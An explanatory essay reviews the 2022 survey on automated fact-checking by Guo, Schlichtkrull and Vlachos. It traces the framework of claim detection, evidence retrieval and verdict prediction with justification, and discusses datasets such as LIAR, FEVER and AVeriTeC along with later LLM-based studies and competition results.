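# "A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking" by Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2022)

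## What the survey is and how it divides up fact-checking

Fact-checking means working out whether a spoken or written claim is true. In external fact-checking, the most visible kind, organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain examine what politicians and other public figures have said. Publishers of newspapers, magazines and books also do internal fact-checking, in which they check their own text before publishing it. Automated fact-checking is the attempt to do some or all of this work with software, mostly using methods from natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022) reviews the research on it and fits it into one framework, which runs from choosing a claim to explaining the verdict.

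Software is attractive mostly because it could save time. A professional can take several hours or even days to check a single claim, and fact-checkers at publishing houses work to tight deadlines. Guo and colleagues cite research in which fewer than half of published articles had gone through any verification. *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers*, by Adair and Yang (2014), described how staff spent their time at PolitiFact, which Adair had founded, and at FactCheck.org. They searched news articles, talk-show transcripts and campaign advertisements every day for claims, then spent hours more researching each one. Adair and Yang were building fact-checking software themselves, so they had a stake in describing the work as slow. According to *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, a paper on identifying claims to check, a typical article on one claim takes about a day to research and write, while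 a meme usually gets from the news media to blogs in two and a half hours.

The shortage of human checkers has not eased since. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, report that the work is still difficult to scale and that fact-checking organisations are increasingly turning to generative AI for help.

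### Who wrote it, and what was missing before

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos all worked in the University of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. Guo is listed first, but Guo and Schlichtkrull contributed equally, according to a footnote. The three posted the survey as a preprint in August 2021, and the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published it in February 2022.

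A European Research Council grant called AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims) supported Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos. Vlachos also had support from a second EU project, MONITIO. According to the AVeriTeC entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, existing systems could at best handle claims like "UK has 3.2 million EU immigrants", which a system can check against one number in a database. The project aimed at claims such as "the United Kingdom has ten times Italy's number of immigrants", for which a system has to find two numbers and compare them.

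The framework developed from earlier work, much of it involving Vlachos. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) started from what journalists do and divided the task into four stages: extract the statements to check, construct questions about them, obtain answers from sources, and use the answers to reach a verdict. Guo and colleagues summarise this proposal as identifying claims, finding evidence and producing verdicts, which leaves out the questions. The omission is slightly odd, because Vlachos and Riedel considered question construction the only novel task in the sequence, since they could map the others onto problems that NLP researchers already studied. The AVeriTeC plan was also to generate several questions per claim and combine the answers. In the 2022 framework, asking questions is only one of several methods for retrieving evidence.

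Vlachos and Riedel also argued that users would trust a system only if it supplied an analysis like a journalist's along with its verdict. But nobody could say exactly what the correct analysis of a given statement was, so they limited the task to predicting the verdict, which a program can score automatically.

Four years later, Thorne and Vlachos (2018) surveyed the field in *Automated Fact Checking*. They found that research groups were often unaware of each other and used conflicting terms. For example, different groups had called the task of deciding whether an article's body supports its headline "fake news detection", "stance classification" and "incongruent headline detection". Thorne and Vlachos sorted the research by a system's inputs, its outputs and the evidence it uses. Guo and colleagues thought this survey was still the closest to an exhaustive overview, and they sorted datasets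 under much the same three headings. But they objected that its framework left out the step of deciding which claims to check, and that it did not cover newer work on explaining verdicts. Thorne and Vlachos had noted that a system working on a whole document must first find the claims in it, but they did not treat this as a separate stage. Other surveys had covered single topics in depth, including rumours on social media, the explanation of verdicts, and tools to assist human fact-checkers, but none of them connected these topics.

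Zeng, Abumansour and Zubiaga (2021) of Queen Mary University of London noticed the same gap and posted their own survey, *Automated Fact-Checking*, in September 2021, within weeks of the Cambridge preprint. They divide the process into two components. Claim detection finds claims and looks for earlier fact-checks of them. Claim validation retrieves documents, selects the relevant sentences and produces a verdict. Neither component includes explaining the verdict, although Zeng and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting neural networks among the open problems. They leave out checking against knowledge bases (stores of structured facts), which they judge too small to cover what fact-checkers need. Their tables list 26 datasets, about half the Cambridge total. They cover textual entailment, the problem of deciding whether one text follows from another, in more depth than the Cambridge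 survey and trace research on it back to 2005.

| Part of the work | Vlachos and Riedel | Zeng and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims | Extract statements | Claim detection, including claim matching | Claim detection |
| Finding evidence | Construct questions, obtain answers | Claim validation (retrieval steps) | Evidence retrieval |
| Reaching a verdict | Reach a verdict | Claim validation (verification step) | Claim verification: verdict prediction |
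| Explaining it | No separate stage | No separate stage | Claim verification: justification production |

### The three stages

Claim detection means choosing which statements to check. The usual test is whether a claim is check-worthy, that is, whether the general public would want to know if it is true. Guo and colleagues give "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" as an example of a check-worthy claim and "water is wet" as one that is not. Some researchers prefer to ask whether a claim is checkable, meaning that readily available evidence could test it. "I woke up at 7 am today" is not checkable, because nobody can collect the evidence.

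Evidence retrieval means finding information beyond the claim itself that supports or refutes it. This information may be text, a table, a knowledge base, an image or metadata such as a publication date. Most systems draw on a source that their designers assume is reliable, such as Wikipedia or the results of a search engine. In such a system a "true" claim is one that agrees with the source, so Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

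Claim verification, the third stage, has two parts. Verdict prediction either labels the claim as supported or refuted, often with a third option for not enough information, or grades it on a scale of truthfulness like the ones journalists use. Justification production explains how the evidence leads to the verdict. Researchers can build the two parts separately or together.

Guo and colleagues define the framework with three stages, but their conclusion lists four components, with verdict prediction and justification production as equals. The definition has no separate stage for justification because some models, such as those that reason by explicit logical rules, produce an explanation as they reach a verdict. The difference is only in how the parts are counted, but there is good reason to judge a system's verdicts and justifications separately. Good evidence helps a system reach the correct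 verdict, while a good justification gives a readable and plausible account of the reasoning the model actually used, even when the verdict is wrong.

Many systems handle evidence retrieval and claim verification as a single task, which Guo and colleagues call factual verification, while claim detection is usually studied separately. The usual design is a pipeline with one model per component, each taking the previous one's output as input. Zeng and colleagues point out that errors accumulate in such a pipeline, so a verification model will do badly if it receives poor evidence or a claim that can't be checked.

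### One claim from start to finish

Guo and colleagues illustrate fact-checking with a claim from the first US presidential debate of 2020, on 29 September. Donald Trump said of manufacturing, "I brought back 700,000 jobs", and added that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had "brought back nothing". Jacobson (2020) checked the claim for PolitiFact and published the result the next day as *During debate, Donald Trump overstates manufacturing job gains*. A person did all the work, but the stages of fact-checking are easy to follow in this example.

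A claim detection system scanning the debate transcript should rank this statement high, because voters in an election year would want to know whether it was true and public employment statistics are available to check it.

For evidence, Jacobson used manufacturing employment figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covering January 2009, when Obama took office, to August 2020. They can yield at least four answers, depending on the period chosen. Under Trump, manufacturing gained about 450,000 jobs before the coronavirus pandemic, but lost 237,000 if the pandemic is included. Under Obama, it lost 192,000 jobs over the whole presidency, but gained 916,000 from the low point of the recession in 2010. A retrieval system would therefore have to find both the right statistics and the right periods. Guo and colleagues mention that the journalist also evaluates the reliability of each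 source at this stage, though their framework has no separate stage for that.

The verdict was False. The 700,000 figure is wrong whichever period one picks. The word "nothing" is harder to judge, because Obama's full term shows a loss, which might suggest that Trump had a point. Jacobson reasoned that if Trump leaves out the pandemic, a fair comparison should also leave out the recession that Obama inherited. The 916,000 jobs added under Obama took roughly seven years, or about 130,000 a year, compared with about 150,000 a year under Trump before the pandemic. A system using the labels that Guo and colleagues favour would mark the claim as refuted.

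A justification has to include that rule of fairness. Software that printed "refuted" above a table of employment figures would show its evidence without explaining why one starting date was better than another. Guo and colleagues call this kind of output a rather weak baseline. They want a justification to explain how the system used the evidence, what it assumed and how it reasoned.

### What falls outside the framework

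The survey is about judging whether individual claims are true, whereas the neighbouring field of fake news detection judges whole news articles. Researchers in that field may also label articles for things other than truth, such as satire, and they often consider the audience a claim reached or the intentions behind it. Giving an article a single label assumes that its claims are all correct or all incorrect, and human fact-checkers rarely work that way. Thorne and Vlachos had already avoided the term "fake news" because people used it for too many things, most prominently for media organisations on the opposing political side.

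The framework also does not cover intent. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads deliberately, and a fact-check of the jobs claim can show that the number is wrong without showing whether the speaker knew that.

Guo and colleagues also treat claim matching, the search for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, as a related task outside the three stages. Zeng and colleagues include it in claim detection. Their choice has some merit, since misleading claims are often repeated and a match saves the rest of the work. Matching is also much easier than that work, because it often only requires measuring how similar two sentences are. However, it cannot help with a claim that nobody has checked before, and old fact-checks go out of date. If a president repeated "I brought back 700,000 jobs" some years later, a checker would need new employment figures.

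### How much research it covers

The survey's tables list 13 datasets for claim detection and 40 for factual verification. Twenty-four of the factual verification datasets have natural inputs, such as the PolitiFact claims in LIAR, and the other 16 have artificial ones, such as the claims that annotators wrote for FEVER by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The 40 range in size from the 106 statements that Vlachos and Riedel assembled in 2014 to the 488,904 in VitaminC, which draws on revisions to Wikipedia pages. All but five are in English only.

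Some of the datasets in the survey do not fit its framework closely. Six of the verification datasets have whole articles as their input, the format that Guo and colleagues associate with fake news detection. Nine contain no evidence beyond the input itself, and another five have only metadata, which in their view does not provide evidence grounding a claim. About a third of the verification datasets therefore cannot be used to train a system to retrieve evidence, as the survey defines that task. The paper's online repository lists the datasets and models it mentions, along with newer work that the maintainers have added since.

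## Choosing claims and finding evidence

Of the survey's 13 claim detection datasets, 11 have labels for whether a claim is check-worthy, and only two for whether it is checkable. The 11 include several collections of rumours, because Guo and colleagues treat rumour detection as a form of check-worthiness. But rumour detectors work on different material, so it is easier to think of claim detection as having three versions: detecting check-worthy claims, detecting checkable claims and detecting rumours.

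The input for check-worthiness detection is usually a political transcript or a set of social media posts. The output is either a yes or no for each sentence or a list ranked by importance. Ranking is closer to how publishers' own fact-checkers choose claims under a deadline. Claims are judged by public interest. ClaimBuster, a popular system for scoring sentences, labels each one as a check-worthy factual statement, an unimportant factual statement, or not a factual statement. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) still uses these labels to find claims worth checking in hate speech.

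A rumour is an unverified story in circulation, usually on social media. A rumour detector classifies each post in a stream as a rumour or not, often using metadata such as likes and reposts. For the PHEME dataset, researchers collected English and German tweets with more than a set number of retweets. Other datasets use a whole thread to represent a claim, since one post may give too little context.

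A claim is checkable if evidence about it is available, regardless of its importance. This rules out opinions, such as "cubist art is beautiful", and private experiences, such as the time somebody woke up.

Early detectors were classifiers with hand-built features, such as up-votes on Reddit, or named entities and verb forms in political transcripts. Neural networks then became popular because they can also use the activity around a post. Some researchers applied an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step, to each branch of replies under a tweet. Others modelled the whole tree of a thread, or used graph neural networks, which work on points and the links between them, to follow a post as it spread from user to user. The way people discuss and share a story is a strong sign of whether it is a rumour. True and false rumours also spread differently, so some systems label posts as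 true rumours, false rumours or non-rumours. Guo and colleagues regard these verdicts as preliminary because the systems reach them without evidence. Detectors that scan everything posted to a network in a day don't have time to look up evidence for each post.

### Who decides what is worth checking

Check-worthiness depends on who is judging and when. In 2021 a false claim about COVID-19 mattered more than one about the Spanish flu. The general public may care less about misinformation that harms a marginalised group than about misinformation aimed at the majority, while claims that come from marginalised groups may get extra scrutiny. Guo and colleagues cite research in which journalists trusted stories from male sources more, and so felt less need to verify them. If a dataset records what journalists chose to check, a model trained on it may reproduce their biases. Selecting claims by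 whether they can be checked doesn't fully solve this, because fact-checkers still have to choose among the checkable claims.

Later work suggests that the worry about subjectivity was justified. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three people annotated the same 100 sentences. Their average agreement on check-worthiness was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This overstates their agreement, because it covers only the 65 sentences in which all three had identified the same claims. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares ranking political statements by check-worthiness, detecting rumours, and spotting Wikipedia sentences that need a citation. A training method that allows for positive examples the annotators missed improved results on rumours and citations, but not on political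 speeches, where the labels were much more subjective.

LLMs can now do some of the labelling, but there is still no agreed definition of the label. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024) tested prompts based on the guidelines written for human annotators, and found that the models' confidence scores gave reliable rankings. *AFaCTA* (2024) covers only whether a claim is verifiable, not whether it is worth checking. In its tests, GPT-4 outperformed human experts on the samples where its answers were fully consistent, while GPT-3.5 tended to miss claims. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of this stage alone, lists newer criteria such as harmfulness and notes that a high-priority claim may have no evidence for or against it.

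### Making a claim stand alone

A sentence that deserves checking may be useless by itself if it refers only to "he" or "the government". Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, built a system that takes an article and returns one claim that a reader can understand without it. A summarisation model picks out the article's central sentences, and another model removes redundant ones. The system then generates a question about each name, pronoun or phrase that might be unclear, and answers it from the rest of the article. A rewriting model uses the answers to add the missing context. For example, in an article about the scrapping of electric scooters, it changed "Bird" to "California scooter sharing start-up Bird". Finally, a classifier selects the most check-worthy sentence.

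A professional fact-checker compared the system's first choice with ClaimBuster's for 50 articles, and judged 68% of the system's sentences central to the article, compared with 24% of ClaimBuster's. The gap in check-worthiness was much smaller, at 44% to 36%. Most of the benefit came from choosing better sentences rather than rewriting them. About 80% of sentences needed no rewriting, and for half of the rest the article lacked the necessary context. When Deng and colleagues used the rewritten sentences as search queries, precision rose by about one percentage point.

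Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that a claim needs more context when the missing context would change the verdict, and that better search results alone are not a sufficient reason to add it. They imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If a system extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may turn up his opposition to regulating AI, and the claim will look false. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency needs no more detail, because only one court fits.

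Their LLM-based extractor, Claimify, discards a sentence if the context doesn't make its meaning clear. To test it, they added as much context as possible to each extracted claim and checked both versions against Google results. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of those from three rival methods. Claimify was only slightly better, and all the text came from one chatbot's answers. Still, even with these recent tools, lost context changed the verdict on roughly one claim in eight or nine.

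### Kinds of evidence and how systems find them

Of the survey's 26 factual verification datasets with evidence beyond metadata, 18 include text, five include knowledge graphs, and three include only tables. Metadata, such as a user's profile, can still help when no other evidence is available.

Textual evidence may come from news articles, academic papers, Wikipedia or the summary of a published fact-check. Many datasets supply the evidence with each claim, so they don't help train a system to search for it. For some datasets, including FEVER, annotators marked the relevant sentences in Wikipedia, and a system has to find them. Other researchers collected search results from the open web, which is closer to what a journalist does. Nobody annotated these results, however, so they may include irrelevant pages and lack necessary ones.

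Tables suit claims about quantities, such as the claim about manufacturing jobs from the 2020 debate. In 2015, Vlachos and Riedel used tables of national statistics to check claims about population and inflation. Later datasets draw on tables from Wikipedia and scientific articles, and some require the system to pick out the cells needed to judge the claim.

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples such as (London, city_in, UK), which form a network of points joined by labelled links. To check a claim, a system has to turn it into a triple, which is not trivial. It then looks for that link, or for a path through other points that makes the link plausible. If it finds neither, the claim may still be true, because even the largest knowledge bases are incomplete. If a graph has no link between a minor politician and her birthplace, for example, the most likely reason is that nobody entered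 it. Counting the claim as false would make sense only if the graph contained every relevant fact.

LLMs can make the same mistake with text. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a check of encyclopaedic claims that an LLM produced from memory. The instructions allow the checking model to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and require "insufficient" if the evidence does not mention the matter. Without this rule, a model confuses missing evidence with contradicting evidence and labels too many claims as false.

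Systems usually search text in two passes. First, a fast method cuts a large collection down to a few candidates. This can be a commercial search engine or a keyword method such as TF-IDF, which favours documents that share the claim's rarer words. Dense retrieval, a newer method when the survey came out, converts texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It can find a document that makes the same point in different words. A slower, more precise model then reranks the candidates. Some systems rerank with a stance detector, which classifies a text as supporting the claim, refuting it or merely reporting it. One system writes questions about the claim and searches for the answers, and another takes account of when the evidence appeared. Some researchers skipped the search and tested their models on claims already paired with the right evidence,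 which Guo and colleagues call unrealistic.

### Which sources to trust

Even a good search depends on the quality of the sources it covers. Most systems treat agreement with their source as truth, so one that relies on Wikipedia will repeat Wikipedia's mistakes. Using the open web doesn't remove the problem, because the designers then rely on the search engine to vet the pages. Guo and colleagues call this a fundamental issue, since some sources are unreliable and even trustworthy ones sometimes contradict each other. Fact-checkers choose their sources by hand. Full Fact, for example, uses tables and legal documents from government organisations. Guo and colleagues suggest that systems could instead measure how far sources agree with each other or with known facts.

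Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested LLMs on sources that disagree. They turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into questions, searched Google for each, and had GPT-4 judge whether the top ten pages supported or refuted the claim. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Iran's Mehr News Agency carried the story and the BBC contradicted it.

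Ge and colleagues then gave three open models information about each outlet, mostly from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Removing pages from low-rated sources after the search, but before ranking the passages, made little difference or made results worse. Ranking passages partly by credibility usually lowered accuracy, since a reliable outlet may have nothing relevant to the claim. It worked better to keep every source and describe the outlet beside each passage when the model answered. Ge and colleagues mention a 10-point gain for one model in the text, but their results show a gain of about three points at most over the best method that ignored the source.

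The ratings also just replace trust in Wikipedia or Google with trust in a website that rates the media. But ordinary readers may be no better at judging which sources are reliable, since the annotators trusted about 70% of those that the website had flagged as unreliable.

### How much depends on the search

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on four datasets to see whether good results in one domain carry over to others. AVeriTeC has political and other claims from the web, SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims paired with Wikipedia passages. ClimateCheck has social media posts about the climate, to be checked against 394,269 scientific abstracts. The models range from random guessing and simple word-based classifiers to two Llama 3.1 LLMs and the top two systems from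 a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC.

Rankings changed with the domain. SANCTUARY, the competition's runner-up, had a macro-F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. On ClimateCheck, SANCTUARY was right 37% of the time, while a simple classifier that used only the words of the claim was right 60% of the time. The ranking of the search methods also reversed. On SciFact, the top five results from AIC CTU, the competition's winner, included 73% of the relevant abstracts, compared with 22% for TF-IDF. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF found 13% of the evidence and AIC CTU found 7%.

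When gold evidence replaced retrieved evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. But they measured this gain only on the Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024. An appendix has a smaller test of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the same prompt throughout:

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Accuracy on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Accuracy on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
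|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Claim and evidence from a TF-IDF search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Claim and gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues take this as proof that retrieval limits even a frontier model. I'm more cautious about the word "limits", because the model got only four more verdicts right with gold evidence than with none on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck. Poor evidence had a much larger effect, more than halving accuracy on AVeriTeC. Perhaps the model followed its instructions and answered "not enough evidence" when the search returned nothing useful, which is sensible but would count as an error. The samples are also small, and newer models have come out since, so the test is only a rough guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

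### Memory as evidence

Guo and colleagues objected to using a language model as the only source for fact-checking, though a score of 81% with no evidence seems to support the approach. They argued that such a system would probably pass on biases from its training and could not justify its verdicts. Researchers had tried this before the survey with an early language model called BERT.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested whether five open models could classify claims from three datasets as supported or refuted. Without evidence, the models were right 53% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gold evidence raised accuracy by 1 to 20 points. The largest gains were on FEVEROUS, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia text and tables. Llama 3.1 70B gained only one point on ClimateFEVER, where it scored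 83% without evidence.

They then placed the gold evidence within filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, so irrelevant text can reduce accuracy even when the right evidence is present. Accuracy was also lower when the evidence was in the middle than at either end. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 75% on ClimateFEVER with no evidence, but at best 44% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through the filler.

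Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, argue for checking claims from a model's memory alone, since searching is slow and introduces its own errors. They measured how well each method separates false claims from true ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0 from memory, while three small models with Google results averaged 77.5. However, GPT-4.1 was not tested with the search results, so this comparison shows the benefit of a bigger model more than that of memory. When asked to give a score directly, the small models averaged 72.0 without search and 77.5 with it.

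Vazhentsev and colleagues also built INTRA, which estimates the truth of a claim from the model's internal activity as it processes the text. INTRA averaged 73.3 and took about a twentieth of the time that search did. But it outputs only a single number, so the survey's objection about justification still holds. A model's memory also contains no evidence about events after its training date.

### Languages other than English

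Of the 53 datasets in the survey's tables, 42 are in English only. One exception is X-Fact, a verification dataset that covers 25 languages. Its makers found that adding training data from other languages did not improve performance, and Guo and colleagues left open the question of how to use such data.

*FactNet* (2026) reports more success. A model trained on claims in ten widely used languages did better on seven other languages in X-Fact, including Arabic, Hindi and Polish, than a model trained on machine translations of the same claims. The gain was 6 to 9 points of macro-F1, but the scores were still low, at 0.44 to 0.48.

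LLMs can work in many languages but tend to do best in English. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on LLMs and facts, reports that translating a prompt into English often improves results, even for claims whose sources are not in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) found that models make more errors when recalling facts in languages with fewer resources. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked models directly for a score, the models gave refusals or similar non-answers to as many as 58% of non-English inputs.

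More multilingual data is available than in 2021. EuroVerdict, for example, has 1,642 entries in eight European languages. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tests how well seven LLMs find earlier fact-checks of a claim in 20 languages. Finding these could save a checker in one country from repeating work done in another. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that most research still covers only English or a few other languages with plenty of data.

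## Reaching a verdict and explaining it

Once a system has a claim and some evidence, it chooses a label. The available labels depend on the dataset, and verdicts are very different in LIAR and FEVER, two of the best-known datasets in the survey.

### Degrees of truth, or agreement with a source

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had rated on six levels: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true and true. A system receives the statement and metadata such as the speaker's party, job and home state, but no evidence. Always choosing the most common label would be right 20.8% of the time. Wang's best text-only model reached 27.0%, and adding all the metadata raised this to 27.4%, or about five more correct answers on 1,283 test statements. Results have remained low. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural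 Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists three other published results for the six labels without metadata, and the best is 34.5%.

The metadata can also reveal the correct label, because its counts of the speaker's past ratings include the statement being tested. If PolitiFact has rated a speaker only once, the counts show that statement's label. Wang therefore advises researchers to subtract the current label before using the counts.

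*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) used artificial claims instead. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences, then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. This produced 185,445 claims. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

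A FEVER label describes only how a claim relates to the text of Wikipedia, so "supported" is a safer label than "true". For example, Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, but the preferred label under FEVER's guidelines for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" was "not enough information", because people can hold two citizenships.

FEVER's scoring rule also takes evidence into account. For a supported or refuted claim, a system must give the right label and return at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators marked. A partial set earns nothing. Claims labelled "not enough information" need only the right label. Suppose a system checks five claims:

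| Correct label | System's label | Evidence returned | Label correct? | Counts towards FEVER score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | The one sentence needed | Yes | Yes |
| Supported | Supported | One of the two sentences needed | Yes | No |
| Refuted | Refuted | An irrelevant sentence | Yes | No |
| Not enough information | Not enough information | None needed | Yes | Yes |
| Refuted | Not enough information | None | No | No |

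The system's label accuracy is 80%, but its FEVER score is only 40%.

The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a system could score 33.3% by always answering "not enough information". The first system that Thorne and colleagues built scored slightly less, 31.87%, although its label accuracy was 50.91%. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winner of a competition later that year scored 64.21%, with a label accuracy of 68.21%.

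The rule can be unfair because the annotators missed some valid evidence. After the competition, volunteers re-examined 618 claims that at least one system had got wrong. They found 308 new sets of evidence and 87 claims wrongly labelled "not enough information".

### From evidence to verdict

Researchers usually treat verdict prediction as textual entailment, where the evidence implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. These three outcomes correspond to FEVER's labels.

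Reaching a verdict is straightforward with one piece of evidence, but about 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Verifying it requires two sentences from different Wikipedia pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other identifying that county as the most populous.

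Teams in the 2018 competition combined evidence in different ways. Columbia's system took a majority vote, which struggles with claims like the one about the riots, since each sentence by itself would count as a vote for "not enough information". University College London's team judged each sentence separately and trained a small neural network to combine the results. The winning team, from the University of North Carolina, joined the sentences into one text and classified that. Later systems in the survey had special components for combining evidence, which also help when a search returns several similar documents and only some contain the answer. By 2024, most competing teams used an LLM for this step.

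### Half-truths, misleading truths and telltale words

Fact-checkers' own labels are hard to use as training data. The MultiFC dataset draws on many websites, whose scales have between 2 and 27 labels, and its makers did not try to map them onto one scale. The makers of another dataset, based on the website Snopes, merged labels but turned "mixture" into "not enough information". This loses a useful distinction, since a checker may have plenty of evidence that one part of a claim is true and another false.

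Guo and colleagues have a similar objection to "half true". If a politician claims that both unemployment and productivity have improved, and only one has, a fact-checker may call the whole statement half true, which averages two clear verdicts. Guo and colleagues suggest splitting such claims, either by hand when building a dataset or automatically.

Later evidence on splitting claims automatically is mixed. Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, argue that it often introduces errors. In their example, a claim describes an actor by a film he starred in, and a system that splits the claim names the wrong man. Their method keeps the claim whole, searches for each name in it, condenses the results and rechecks any verdict in which the model has low confidence. They compared it with four methods that split claims or reason in steps, all using the same LLM. Their method beat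 the best rival by just under two points of macro-F1 on claims that require three or four linked facts, but lost by 2.5 points to FOLK, a splitting method, on claims that require two.

Leaving claims whole does not explain all of the gain, since without the rechecking step the method fell slightly behind the best rival on three-fact claims. These claims are also chains, in which one fact identifies the subject of the next. The survey's example about unemployment and productivity has two independent parts, so splitting it is less likely to obscure who or what the claim is about.

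Splitting doesn't help with a statement that is true but misleading. Someone who has never played chess can truthfully say, "I have never lost a game of chess". A politician can cherry-pick the years that make a trend look good. Guo and colleagues suggest either adding labels for specific kinds of deception or relying more on justifications to explain why a claim misleads.

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos object to artificial claims because a model can learn the annotators' habits instead of how to check facts. They cite research on one such dataset shortcut, in which telltale words in the claim largely determined the predictions of models trained on FEVER. A likely cause is that most annotators struggled to negate a claim without just adding "not". FEVER's makers noticed this in trials and redesigned the annotation tool to discourage it. But if "not" still appears mostly in refuted claims,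 a model can guess the label without reading any evidence.

A model given only the claim, like the word-based classifiers that Usmanova and colleagues tested, can expose such shortcuts. VitaminC, a later dataset, makes them less useful by pairing a claim with two almost identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supports it, so a model can't determine the verdict from the claim's wording alone.

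### AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) addresses several of these problems with a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke down each fact-check into questions and answers, with about 2.6 questions per claim and a web source for each answer, and wrote a justification for the verdict. A different annotator then judged the claim from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the process, and if they also disagreed, the claim was dropped.

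The dataset adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". One claim with this label is that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim is right about the longer period but leaves out the 2018 rise.

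Some older datasets included evidence from after the claim, which a fact-checker at the time could not have seen. AVeriTeC's annotators could search only for pages published before the claim, but this restriction was imperfect because Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and when annotators could not date the claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which might be several days later. About 6% of answers in the development set, which researchers use to tune their systems, came from fact-checking websites, mostly because another organisation had already checked the claim.

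A second group re-annotated 100 of the claims to measure agreement. Agreement on the verdict was 0.619 on a version of kappa that assumes all four labels are equally likely by chance, which means about 71 of the 100 claims received the same verdict. Fleiss' kappa, which accounts for most claims being refuted, was lower, at 0.503. People therefore disagree fairly often about these verdicts, and a system's score should be interpreted with that in mind.

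Scoring the evidence is harder than in FEVER, since the same fact may appear on many websites. Schlichtkrull and colleagues matched each system's questions and answers to the annotators' using METEOR, which measures how similar the wording is. A verdict counted only if the evidence scored at least 0.25. But the two groups of annotators averaged just 0.22 against each other, below this threshold, often because they had used different sources or wording to reach the same verdict.

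### Competition results

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition on this dataset. The competition had 21 entries, and the winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. Many of the leading teams found that writing questions about the claim was essential for a good search, which supports Vlachos and Riedel's (2014) emphasis on questions.

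The winner did well on refuted claims (73%) and supported ones (64%), but poorly on not enough evidence (12%) and on conflicting evidence (19%), the new label for misleading claims. About two-thirds of the claims were refuted, so ignoring the rarer labels lowered a system's score only slightly. One team stopped its model from using them at all and still came fifth.

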